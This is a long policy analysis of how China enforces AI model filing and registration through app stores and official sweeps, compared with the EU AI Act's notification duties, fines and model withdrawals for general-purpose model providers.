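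After the company saves the form, the status changes to "Pending Verification", then to "Active" if Apple accepts the documents. The authorisation makes it harder for a developer to use a number copied from the public register, a weakness described in the previous section. But the letter could still be forged. Apple would have to ask DeepSeek to be sure it was genuine, and the help page describes only comparing names and numbers.

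The travel company must also deal with the second declaration. If travellers can publish their AI-written itineraries for other users to read, the app distributes AI-generated content, so the company needs a security assessment in its own name and cannot rely on DeepSeek's paperwork.

Finally, the company must complete its own launch registration, which Sabio describes as a separate step from Apple's form. Apple's list of required details includes the model's filing number but not the app's launch number. A company could apparently satisfy Apple with DeepSeek's number and letter without completing the only registration it is responsible for itself. Apple would have no reason to notice the omission, though a local official might later.

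Apple's form leaves a similar gap because it accepts an approved filing of either type, "Large Language Model" or "Algorithm". Sabio advises developers to use the algorithm option for tools such as speech synthesis. But a chatbot developer might hold an algorithm filing and lack the more demanding filing that a public chatbot with its own model requires. A reviewer who only looked for a matching entry would miss the mistake. To catch it, the reviewer would have to know which filing the product needed, and Chinese lawyers find some of those cases unclear.

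### An app whose model has no Chinese filing

Now suppose the travel app uses ChatGPT. OpenAI does not offer its services in mainland China, and neither does Anthropic, the maker of Claude, according to Sabio. ChatGPT has no entry in the register, so the developer has no name or number to type in. A genuine contract with OpenAI would not help, because Apple requires the other company to appear in the register as the owner of the filed model.

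The developer cannot get around this with a launch registration either, because that procedure is only for apps that call a filed model, as AppInChina's *China AI Compliance Checker for Apps* also notes. The app would remain in Apple's other stores but not in the Chinese one.

The usual remedy is to replace the model, for example by sending requests from Chinese users to DeepSeek or Qwen and keeping ChatGPT for everyone else. The developer then has to maintain and test two versions and sign a second contract, and the Chinese version may answer differently. This is still much less work than taking the developer's own model through the full filing procedure. AppInChina adds that a developer with no Chinese company cannot file or register directly and must work through a local partner. AppInChina sells that service, so a foreign developer would do well to confirm this with a regional CAC office.

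Altered models are harder to handle. If a developer takes DeepSeek's published weights and trains them further on a million hotel reviews, the result is no longer the model that DeepSeek filed, so the developer may not be able to use launch registration. Sabio says such models need the full filing, while AppInChina's checker refers developers to the local cyberspace office. A store would struggle to detect the change, because the developer could enter DeepSeek's name and number, perhaps with a genuine letter from an earlier contract, and the app would look the same to a reviewer.

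### An app that switches its AI off in China

The travel company could also keep its listing by removing the AI features for Chinese users. Apple tells developers to answer no if their app has no such features or if it disables or geoblocks them in mainland China. Geoblocking means refusing a feature to users who appear to be in a certain place. Developers who answer no do not have to provide a filing number or an authorisation.

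The option to remove AI features from the Chinese version of an app makes the duty less harsh for foreign companies. A photo editor with one AI filter can stay in the Chinese store without that filter, and its developer does not have to negotiate with a Chinese model provider for a minor feature. Chinese users lose the filter, including those who would have used it harmlessly. The option doesn't help the developer of an app that is only a chatbot, since there would be nothing left to sell.

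Apple's check is weak because it has to rely largely on the developer's word. A developer can use its server to hide the filter during review and switch it on a week later without releasing a new version of the app. Stores have seen this trick with other kinds of violation. Huawei warns that if a developer hides prohibited content during review and enables it afterwards, it may permanently remove all of the developer's apps and freeze the account. That may deter a company with twenty successful apps, but it is little threat to someone who opened the account for one chatbot and can open another under a relative's name.

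The developer could also make an honest mistake, because it may not realise that a customer service tool bought from another firm uses generative AI, or that text-to-speech counts as synthesis. Sabio says developers should answer yes for both kinds of feature. Apple now asks every developer directly, which at least makes such mistakes easier to correct before release than they were during the 2023 removals.

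### AI that comes with the phone

The duties in Articles 13 and 25 concern apps that developers offer through a store, but an assistant built into a phone's operating system may never go through a store. The CAC dealt with built-in assistants directly in July 2026, when it published filings for seven AI services on phones.

Apple's local subsidiary, Apple Technology Development (Shanghai), submitted Apple Intelligence for registration, and the filing took effect on 8 July, according to Global Times' *Apple Intelligence completes registration for mobile generative AI services in China*. Alibaba told Global Times that it would build Qwen into Apple's systems for phones, tablets, computers and headsets.

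Apple still needed a filing, even though Alibaba had filed Qwen long before. If Apple Intelligence had only passed questions to an unchanged Qwen, the lighter launch registration might have been enough, as it is for the travel app with DeepSeek. But the heavier procedure fits Apple's case because Apple also runs its own models on the phone and offers them to the public under its own name.

Huawei, Xiaomi and Samsung each run a registered app store, where they must check other companies' filings, and each also had to file its own phone AI. Customers get the built-in service without going through a store, so the CAC has to do that check itself. This is little work for the regulator because only a handful of companies make most phones. Checking every developer of AI apps the same way would be far more work.

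The phone makers are also unusually easy to hold responsible because they need official approval to sell their devices. The iPhone licence records include AI filing numbers, which suggests that officials are linking approval of the phone to approval of the AI inside it.

The technology analyst Liu Dingding told Global Times in July that Apple's registration did not mean an immediate launch. Apple plans to launch the feature five months after the filing.

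### Fines and lost listings

For many providers, losing a listing would cost more than the fine. The rules on human-like AI set the clearest amounts. Where other laws set no penalty, the authorities first warn or publicly criticise the provider and order it to correct the violation. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can add a fine of RMB 10,000 to RMB 100,000 (about $1,500 to $15,000), according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). If the violation endangers people's lives or health and causes harm, the fine rises to between RMB 100,000 and RMB 200,000.

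A hypothetical companion app has 100,000 monthly users, 5,000 of whom pay RMB 30 a month. Its monthly revenue is RMB 150,000, so the highest ordinary fine equals about 20 days of revenue. Each month 20% of paying users leave, and new downloads normally replace them. If every store removes the app, existing users can keep it, but nobody replaces those who leave. The provider then loses RMB 30,000 of its normal revenue in the first month, RMB 54,000 in the second and RMB 73,200 in the third. The three-month total of RMB 157,200 exceeds the highest ordinary fine, and losses pass RMB 200,000 by the end of the fourth month.

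Being kept out of a store hurts a new app even more, because it has no existing users. The store can also act sooner than the regulator. It may refuse an app on the day it finds the filing missing, while the regulator usually imposes a fine under these rules only after a warning and a failure to comply.

If a provider also sells subscriptions on its own website and gets half its new customers there, it would lose income only half as fast after its app is removed. For such a provider, an order from the authorities to stop the service is more serious than anything a store can do, because the order covers the website too. The authorities can impose it in the same cases as the ordinary fine.

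The CAC also uses the stores to impose its own sanctions. In November 2025 it responded to breaches of the labelling rules with warnings, correction orders and app-store removals, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*. For a provider that depends on store downloads, removal would probably have hurt more than a fine of a few thousand dollars.

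## Finding unfiled and disguised apps after they are listed

An app that has passed a store's check can still break the registration rules if its developer gave false answers or something changed afterwards. Chinese officials look for such apps through nationwide sweeps and company inspections. Outside China, the best evidence of what store review misses concerns a different rule, the ban on apps that make fake nude images of real people.

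### What a filing number proves

A matching filing number shows only that the CAC accepted a service of that name from that company. The app may now do something different, and the store cannot see which model the developer's server calls.

Besides making a false declaration, a developer may change an app's functions after approval. For example, an update may add a chat window to a document reader that needed no filing. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) says in *外资企业大模型落地中国* that adding chat, summaries, translation or code generation to existing software can create new duties, even if the product has been on sale in China for years. A developer could therefore unknowingly break the rules with an ordinary update.

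The model can also change while the app on the phone stays the same. The developer might switch to a cheaper model or train the filed one further on the company's own data. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗* explains that some changes do not normally affect a filed model's status, such as writing new instructions for it, connecting it to a document library or setting the format of its answers. The public rules do not say how much further training makes a new filing necessary. The article suggests considering whether the weights have changed, whether the model can do substantially different things and whether the company now controls it independently. Even if a store noticed a change of model, it would have trouble deciding whether the developer had broken a rule.

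Officials can get better evidence than a store usually has, because they can visit the company and ask for its server settings, contracts and bills from its model supplier. But visits take time, so officials first have to decide which companies to visit.

### The sweeps of 2025 and 2026

The CAC runs regular campaigns against online abuses under the name Qinglang, or "Clear and Bright". In late April 2025 it began one on AI. According to the China Media Project, its targets included unregistered services, weak data security and tutorials on undressing and face-swapping tools. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* describes two phases. The first dealt with products and the companies behind them, covering issues such as unfiled models, training data and missing labels. The second dealt mainly with misuse of AI, such as spreading rumours or impersonating others.

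By June 2025, Chinese authorities had acted on more than 3,500 AI products, including apps, agents and mini-programs (small programs that run inside a larger app), according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025). They had also removed more than 960,000 pieces of content and shut nearly 3,700 accounts.

Many of those products may have been agents, judging by Shanghai's part in the campaign. The city's internet regulator worked through 15 large platforms, including the social network Xiaohongshu and the video site Bilibili, and about 2,700 agents had been removed by mid-June, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). If the national total includes these agents, counted in the same way, they made up about three quarters of it. Such agents are often small bots set up inside a platform,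 with no store listing of their own, so the campaign may have removed far fewer store apps than the headline figure suggests.

In November 2025 Shanghai's regulator ordered local app stores to take down 54 "noncompliant" apps and penalised three websites that had refused to change their practices, according to MLex's *Shanghai tightens AI enforcement, echoing Chinese government's broader crackdown* (2025). "Noncompliant" may not mean unfiled. The CAC removed apps for missing AI labels that same month, according to MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025), and an app with a valid filing can be removed for a labelling failure.

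The next campaign gave registration more prominence. The CAC announced it on 30 April 2026 as a four-month campaign, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). The CAC put failure to file or register first in its list of problems for the opening phase, ahead of weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels. In a statement reprinted in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), the CAC reported on 6 July that it had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents, along with more than 6 million pieces of content, 26,000 accounts and 1,300 AI goods on sale.

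The CAC said it had "dealt with" (*chuzhi*, 处置) the 14,000 products, a verb that can cover orders to correct a fault as well as removals. Global Times translated it as "removed", so English-language readers may think that all 14,000 were taken down.

| Action | Products affected |
|---|---|
| National campaign, April to June 2025 | More than 3,500 apps, mini-programs and agents |
| Shanghai's share of that campaign, to mid-June 2025 | About 2,700 agents |
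| Shanghai's order to local stores, November 2025 | 54 apps |
| National campaign, first phase, April to July 2026 | More than 14,000 websites, apps and agents |
| National campaign, later total, by September 2026 | 2,400 apps |

The last figure comes from the OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, with a summary written by AI. The entry probably describes the second phase, because it mentions the misinformation, impersonation and harm to minors that the CAC had said it would tackle next. The CAC had moved on to other violations, and the later total counts only apps, so the fall from 14,000 to 2,400 doesn't show that more companies had registered.

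Regulators in Beijing combined the platforms' own checks with routine patrols, automated screening and tips. Jiangsu opened a channel for complaints about AI, and Guangdong followed up its automated searches with human review, site visits and formal talks with companies. Searches that rely partly on complaints are more likely to find products that annoy or frighten people than inoffensive unregistered ones, such as a recipe assistant.

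Huawei responded to the campaign by adding a special review of AI filings and labels to its app store. Stores had already been required to check filings for more than three years. The new review suggests that even a large store with a licensing team had not checked every AI app thoroughly before.

### Why the totals are hard to interpret

None of these totals separates unregistered products from those with other faults, so the 14,000 could include thousands of unregistered services or a few hundred. An undressing tool, a chatbot with a weak filter and a properly run translation app without a launch number may each count as one product, and some products probably had more than one fault.

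The CAC also did not publish how many products its officials examined, so the share with violations is unknown. It would be more than half if they examined 20,000 products, but less than 1% if they examined two million. Even with the total, the share would be hard to interpret without knowing how officials chose the products, since inspectors who follow up complaints can expect to find more violations than those who pick apps at random.

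When the 2026 campaign began, the register held 868 filed services and 530 registered apps or features, 1,398 entries in all. The first phase acted on about 14,000 products, ten times as many. The published figures could mean that unregistered AI was much more common than registered AI, or that most of these products were small agents that did not need numbers of their own.

Growth in the register may be better evidence about registration. Between the end of April and the end of October 2026, filings rose by 377, or 43%, and launch registrations by 425, or 80%. We would expect launch registrations to grow faster if the campaign had frightened companies into registering products that call another company's model. But many companies were adding AI features at the time and would have registered anyway. The CAC could separate the two effects by publishing how many of the new entries were for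 products already on the market.

### Police inspections of registered services

On 6 December 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security published the results of inspections that local police had carried out during the year. The police inspected AI models and services that were already filed or registered, so the inspections test what can be inferred about a company from its filing or registration number.

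The police found problems with the source, labelling or use of training data at more than 60% of the companies they inspected, according to ITHome's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026). One leading developer had outsourced data labelling and let the supplier choose and train the workers, without supervising this or knowing how it was done. Developers must submit their labelling rules when they file a model, so officials may have approved rules that a company had no way to apply to its supplier's workers.

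More than 200 services had no proof that they had met China's cybersecurity grading rules, under which operators classify their systems by importance and have them assessed. Some companies' privacy policies did not match what they did with users' data. Technical faults included interfaces that let strangers use a model without proper identification and models that could be made to reveal passwords or personal information. The bureau thought most operators had focused on making models "say fewer wrong things" and had neglected control over where data went.

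The bureau concluded that filing is an entry procedure and not proof of safety. This is fair, because the provincial reviewers see the documents and the model at a single point in time, and a password can leak or a supplier can hire untrained workers later.

The 60% figure has the same weakness as the CAC's totals, because neither ITHome nor Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题* (2026) gives the number of companies inspected or explains how the police chose them. A missing record and a serious breach may also count equally. Still, the police inspected companies that had gone through an official procedure and found that many had not kept their promises.

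The bureau also found many companies that had not registered because they thought their supplier's filing covered them. It reminded them that they must complete their own registration and safety assessment. Mondaq describes a company that made this mistake after adding a question-and-answer feature based on a filed model. The local internet regulator found the feature during a special inspection and told the company to register.

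The CAC could look for these companies more systematically by comparing DeepSeek's and Alibaba's lists of paying API customers with the register of launch numbers. It could then ask customers with no entry what they use the model for. Many would be exempt, for instance because only their employees use the model. The comparison would miss companies that run downloaded weights, but it would cover the group that the police say misunderstands the rules.

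### Undressing apps in the Apple and Google stores

The Tech Transparency Project (TTP), an American non-profit that investigates technology companies, has tested the Apple and Google app stores for "nudification" apps, which use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of a real person into a fake nude image. Both stores already had rules against sexual content, and Google's explicitly banned apps that claim to undress people.

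For *Broken Promises* (January 2026), Tech Transparency Project researchers searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress". They tested dozens of the top results and dozens more apps from a list supplied by the broadcaster CNBC. To avoid harming anyone, they used AI-generated pictures of women who do not exist. They asked image and video apps to undress the woman, and face-swap apps to put her face on a nude body. They tried only free features, but also counted some apps that visibly offered suitable templates to paying customers.

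TTP found 64 such apps, with 55 in Google's store, 47 in Apple's and 38 in both. After TTP shared its list, Google removed 31 apps. Apple said it had removed 28, though TTP counted 27.

The analytics firm AppMagic estimated that the apps had a combined 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue. Many of the apps were general photo editors or face-swap toys, and the figures cover all uses, so they do not measure demand for fake nudes. TTP also counted apps that put women in bikinis or other minimal clothing, which some developers insisted was allowed.

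Tech Transparency Project's April follow-up, *Dangerous by Design*, used a more systematic procedure. The researchers created new accounts, typed seven search terms into each store and tested the first ten apps returned for each term, including advertisements. This produced 46 different apps from Apple's store, 18 of which could undress women (39%), and 49 from Google's, 20 of which could (41%). These percentages apply to searches for words like "deepnude", and the share among all photo apps would be much lower.

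A working paper from researchers at Cornell and Georgetown comes closer to giving a rate for one type of product, face-swap apps. The researchers hand-tested 155 from the two stores that had harmless descriptions, and 109 could make nude images without the subject's consent, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores*. Another 16 refused some attempts but not others.

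Apple removed 15 apps after the April report and warned the developers of six more, according to Zhitong's *Explicitly prohibited yet rampant!* (2026). Apple said that others on the list did not break its rules, so some of the 18 were disputed, and a critic of TTP could fairly say that the count depends on what one treats as a violation. But Apple accepted that many should not have been there, and they had all passed its review.

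Some of these apps were hardly disguised. Anne Helmond, a media scholar at Utrecht University, pointed out in the same article that an app that looks like a general image generator may pass review even if people can misuse it. A reviewer who only asks such an app for a picture of a castle won't learn how it handles a photograph of a real person. The same app can also behave differently in each store. The Android version of one video app made a topless video on request, while the iPhone version refused but would make a bikini video.

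When TTP tested Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, Grok's own app blocked attempts to undress women in uploaded photographs. But another app, from a developer in Tokyo, used Grok to generate images and produced a topless picture of the test figure. The developer said it had not known that Grok could make such images, and tightened its settings. If Grok had a filing number, both apps could have displayed it truthfully, so a store could not have used it to detect the difference in the filters around the model.

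### Apps that change after review

AI Forensics, a European non-profit, investigated a network of more than 400 apps and websites that concealed its purpose more carefully, according to International Business Times' *Hundreds of Innocent-Looking AI Apps Secretly Hid Sexual Deepfake Tools*, which summarises findings published by WIRED. The apps looked like pet-photo editors, language tutors or workout coaches. Depending on factors such as the user's location and language, they loaded a different interface, where users could buy credits to make sexual images and videos from photographs. A reviewer could therefore open an app and see only a pet-photo editor.

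AI Forensics first noticed the network in early September 2026. Its lead researcher, Paul Bouchaud, reverse-engineered the apps and found a list of related apps and web addresses, which led him to the rest of the network. That month, 27 of the apps were live on Google Play, with more than 350,000 combined downloads. At one point the operators were registering about 30 new websites a week.

Google had already removed most of the apps when WIRED contacted it. Apple removed 19 afterwards and said that they had changed after passing its review. That would explain how the apps entered the store, but Apple had also processed payments for the hidden service, so it had continuing contact with the sellers. The investigation suggests that a store can find disguised apps more easily by looking for shared features, such as code, web addresses or advertising accounts, than by opening each app again. A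 store could use the same method to find unregistered chatbots when one studio has published many copies under different names.

Apple revised its rules for developers on 16 October 2026. The new rule 2.5.19 prohibits hidden, dormant and undocumented features and requires an app's functions to be clear to users and reviewers. A developer who tries to conceal such a feature in the app's code will lose the app and the developer account, according to TuttoTech's *Apple cambia le regole dell’App Store* (2026). Apple also now explicitly requires apps that let people create or share content to prevent and remove intimate images made without consent. Three months earlier, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, had demanded that Apple and Google remove apps that make such images, according to Digital Trends' *Apple is tightening App Store rules*.

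An older rule already banned hidden features, and Apple was enforcing it on a large scale, so the main change is that developers now have a clearer warning. Clubic's *Apple bannit de l'App Store les fonctions cachées* reports that in 2025 Apple found hidden features in 22,000 submissions and removed nearly 59,000 apps that had become tools for fraud after being approved as games or utilities. The figures don't show how many changed apps Apple missed, or how long the 59,000 had been available.

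The rule fits some registration failures better than others. If a developer tells Apple that an app has no AI in China and later switches on a chatbot there, Apple can use the rule because the chatbot is an undocumented feature. But to notice the chatbot, Apple would have to test the app as a user in China sees it. Apple's review has already missed apps that look different depending on the user's location. In July, the news site 9to5Mac found dozens of betting services in Apple's Brazilian store that looked like games or utilities to anyone outside Brazil.

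A rule against hidden features is harder to apply to a change of model. If a travel app replaces DeepSeek with an unfiled model on its server, the app's code and chat window stay the same, and the developer has hidden only who supplies an existing feature. Apple could still act on the false filing number, but it would not discover the change by inspecting the app's code.

### How far a content ban resembles a check for a number

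The nudification studies test store review on a harder task than checking for filing numbers. To enforce a ban on undressing apps, a reviewer has to guess how people might misuse a photo editor and try it, whereas finding a missing filing number takes only a lookup. An openly AI-powered app with no number should therefore be easy to catch, and the 40% failure rate in TTP's searches doesn't show how many such apps a store would miss.

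The two tasks become more alike when a developer lies. A store that missed a deepfake service disguised as a pet editor could also miss an unfiled chatbot disguised the same way. The chatbot might be even harder to detect because nobody is likely to complain about it. Fake nudes have victims and attract the attention of journalists and city attorneys, while users of an unregistered chatbot may be happy with it and not know that it lacks a registration number.

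Outside researchers could fill part of this gap, as TTP did with a few made-up photographs. They could check the numbers that Chinese AI apps display against the public register. Suppose a researcher randomly sampled 1,000 of a store's apps that advertise AI features and are subject to the display rule, and found that 80 had no valid number. The researcher could then estimate that 8% of such apps lack one, give or take about 1.7 percentage points. No one can make that estimate from the 14,000 products in the CAC's campaign. Checking how many of the other 920 apps really use the model they name would require access to their servers or their suppliers' records.

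## How the EU fines providers and orders models off the market

The European Union's AI Act makes the provider of a general-purpose AI model responsible for following the rules. If the provider breaks them, the European Commission can fine it or require it to take the model off the EU market. The EU does not issue a filing number that an app store could check.

Fines and orders only work if the Commission can identify the provider and the provider has something to lose in Europe. Both are likely for the notification duty, which applies only to developers of very large models, because most of these developers are well-known companies with many European customers.

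### What counts as placing a model on the market

The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is roughly the product a company builds around a model, such as a chatbot. Both can be "made available on the market". According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, this means supplying them for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. "Placing on the market" means doing this for the first time.

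The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples of how a provider can place a model on the market. The provider can offer the model through an API, an app store, a website or a cloud service, upload it to a public repository, include it in a software package, hand over a physical copy or install it on a customer's own computers. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* lists many of these examples. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

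A provider can place a model on the market through nearly any distribution channel, but only the first release counts as the placing. Alibaba, for example, opened the Qwen3.8-Max API nine days before it published the weights. If companies in the EU could use the API from the start, Alibaba placed the model on the EU market the day the API opened, and the free release of the weights only added another channel.

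A free release is covered if it is part of a commercial activity. A company that gives away weights to attract customers to its cloud platform probably meets this condition, while a student who publishes a small model as a hobby may not.

The provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* notes that this can include a person who uploads a model to a repository. The provider of the Qwen weights on Hugging Face is therefore Alibaba, which uploaded them, and not Hugging Face.

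The model must also be supplied in the EU. The final guidelines specify this in every example, while the draft did not, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). A company that opens its API only to American customers has not placed the model on the EU market. The company's position is less clear if one of those customers sells a product in Europe that contains the model. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs a guide to the Act, thinks the developer could still have duties in that case, but says this remains to be confirmed in practice.

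### When a developer must notify the Commission

Most of a provider's duties apply only if it places the model on the EU market. The provider must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there before it places the model on the market. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties, unless the model has systemic risk. Any provider of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

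Notification can be due earlier because it depends on training. Under Article 51, the Commission presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or the provider learns that it will.

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations, spread evenly over 90 days. The run passes the threshold on day 30, so the developer must notify the Commission by day 44 at the latest, when training is about half finished. But the developer knew before training started that the run would pass the threshold, so the two weeks probably began when it settled on the plan, and the notification may be due before training has properly started. The Commission takes this view in *The Commissions'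 enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, where it tells providers to notify when they know they are developing such a model.

The Commission's reading, that the duty to notify can begin before a model's release, seems stronger. The two-week rule refers to a condition that the provider knows it *will* meet, and those words would have little purpose if the duty began only at release. A developer could object that the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a half-trained model is not yet covered and the Commission need not be notified about it. Orrick points out that the Commission said in 2025 that it would clarify how the duties apply during development, so developers had some reason to be unsure.

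A developer can notify the Commission and argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the amount of computing used to train it. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model counts as having systemic risk from the moment it met the condition for that classification. A developer that waits for the decision before assessing the model's risks could therefore already be late.

The Commission has no easy way to discover a missing notification, because neither a store reviewer nor a user can tell from a chatbot's answers how much computing went into training it. The Future of Life Institute describes several ways the AI Office can receive a tip. A panel of independent scientists can send it an alert if a simple majority of the members agree, and the office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. National authorities can ask the office to act. Companies that build products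 on a model can complain about the provider, and they know more about the model than most outsiders because they receive some of its documentation. But they depend on the model, so they have little reason to start a process that might end in its withdrawal.

### From a dialogue to a fine

If the AI Office suspects a provider has broken the rules, it will usually begin by talking to the company. The Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice. The office began holding them in August 2025, when it had no power to compel anyone, and plans to continue or intensify them.

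If talking is not enough, the office can formally request documents and information under Article 91. A provider that ignores the request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine, even if its model otherwise complies with the rules. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, makes the same point in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The office can then evaluate the model itself under Article 92 to settle whether the provider complied, if its documents left that unclear, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and require access through an API or other technical means, including source code, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). The procedural rules for these evaluations took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations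 and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Access used to depend on the provider's goodwill. The Next Web reported that the EU had asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026.

The next step is a request for measures. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can ask a provider to:

- comply with its duties under Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the EU representative
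- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk across the EU
- restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission may discuss the matter with the provider first, but does not have to. If the provider of a model with systemic risk promises to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, which companies can settle with promises about their future behaviour.

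The third measure has no condition beyond the one that applies to all three, which is that the Commission considers it "necessary and appropriate". A provider is partly protected by the procedural rights that EU product law gives to manufacturers, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. The authority must give its exact reasons and normally allow the company at least ten working days to respond.

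Finally, the Commission can fine the provider under Article 101. It must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply. The provider can then challenge the fine in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

The Commission does not have to take all these steps in order. The Future of Life Institute reads Article 101 as a free-standing power, so the Commission could fine a provider for a breach without first asking it to correct anything.

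### How large the fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum as 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with an annual turnover of *T*, the maximum is therefore the larger of 0.03 × *T* and €15 million. The two are equal at a turnover of €500 million, since 15 million divided by 0.03 is 500 million. These are examples for three hypothetical companies:

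| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40 million | €1.2 million | €15 million | 37.5% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

The rule could be much harsher for a small company. A start-up that trains a large model with investors' money while it still has few customers could face a maximum fine larger than its whole turnover. For most fines on AI systems, the Act caps the amount for smaller companies at the lower of the two figures. Article 101 has no such protection for providers of models, although the Commission must still keep the fine proportionate.

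Basing the maximum fine on the preceding year's turnover favours companies that grow quickly. If a developer's turnover rises from €5 billion one year to €20 billion the next, the maximum fine in the second year is €150 million, or 0.75% of that year's turnover.

Christoph calculates that the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. He also gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that refuse information or access. Article 101 does not contain this lower maximum. It applies the 3% rule to all four grounds for a fine: breaking the Act's relevant provisions, failing to answer an information request properly, ignoring a requested measure and refusing access for an evaluation.

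Fines may be far below the maximum. When setting them, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and any commitments the provider has made, including under a code of practice.

For a large provider, losing the European market could cost more than the fine. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion earns €5 billion of it from one model in the EU. That is €13.7 million a day, so the maximum fine equals about 44 days of EU revenue. Withdrawing the model for three months would lose the company about twice as much as the fine.

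The Commission enforces a withdrawal by threatening to fine a provider that refuses, but on the same figures that threat may be too weak. A company that looked only at revenue might prefer a €600 million fine to losing €5 billion a year. The Commission could perhaps fine it again if it kept refusing. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments once, in a sentence on how to set the amount, without specifying when the Commission may impose them or how high they can be.

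The rules on daily penalties are clearer for some AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, lets the AI Office charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company disobeys certain decisions. For the company in the example, the maximum would be about €2.7 million a day, a fifth of its daily revenue in the EU. Even so, a large company would have other reasons to obey, such as its offices and bank accounts in Europe and business customers who do not want to buy an illegal product.

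### Whether a late notice is enough for a fine

Article 101 does not explicitly mention notification. If a provider misses the two-week deadline but otherwise complies, the Commission has to rely on the first ground for fines, which covers breaches of "the relevant provisions of this Regulation".

The Future of Life Institute considers it "highly plausible" that these words include Article 52. The Act gives providers several procedural duties, including notification, and the first ground is not expressly limited to the substantive duties in Articles 53 and 55. Article 52 would also be weak if a provider could ignore its deadline without penalty.

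The broad reading of "relevant", which would allow fines for breaches of Article 52, is probably right, but no court has ruled on it. A provider's lawyers could argue that the word is too vague to support a fine that might reach hundreds of millions of euros. They could also point out that Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54 but leaves out Article 52. However, Article 93 also leaves out Article 55, which contains the main safety duties for the most capable models, and it is hard to believe that the legislators meant to leave breaches of those duties without a fine.

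Even on the broad reading, the Commission would have to prove intention or negligence. This should be easy if a developer planned a run of 3 × 10^25 operations and told nobody. It would be harder if the developer expected to stay just below the threshold but passed it after extending the training, especially if it notified the Commission as soon as it realised. A large fine would also be difficult to defend as proportionate if the notice was three weeks late and the delay caused no harm.

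If the Commission suspects that a provider is hiding a model, a safer route is to ask how much computing the provider used for training. If the provider lies or refuses to answer, the Commission can fine it on the second ground, which explicitly covers information requests. Article 52 also allows the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk without waiting for a notification. The provider then has to meet the safety duties, so not notifying would gain it little once the Commission found out about the model.

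### Who would carry out a withdrawal

The Commission sends an Article 93 request to the provider, which has to carry it out. The article does not give the Commission power to order an app store, a cloud platform or a phone maker to remove the model.

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, so the Act does not specify exactly what either involves for a model. Withdrawing a system means preventing it from becoming available on the market when it is already in the supply chain. Recalling a system means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it. A provider would presumably apply the same meanings to a model, but the Commission would do well to specify in its request what it wants the provider to switch off.

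Withdrawing a model that stays on the provider's own servers is technically simple. If the Commission asked Alibaba to withdraw Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba could reject API requests from EU customers and remove its own apps from the European app stores. It would have to tell any other cloud company that resold access to stop serving EU customers too.

Closing access to a model would also disrupt other companies that had built products on it. If a Dutch firm had built a homework helper on the Qwen API, the helper would stop working when Alibaba closed access, even though the firm had broken no rule. The Commission could give Alibaba several weeks to close existing accounts so that such firms had time to switch models, but the model would then stay in use for longer. The Commission could instead ask Alibaba to restrict supply by refusing new customers while existing ones switched.

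Published weights are harder to withdraw, because Alibaba could delete its own uploads but not other people's copies.

If the provider refuses to act, the Commission can fine it. Collecting the fine should be possible if the company has European subsidiaries. Collecting it from a foreign developer that has only released open weights would be much harder, particularly since an open-source provider may not need a representative in the EU.

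### What app stores owe under EU law

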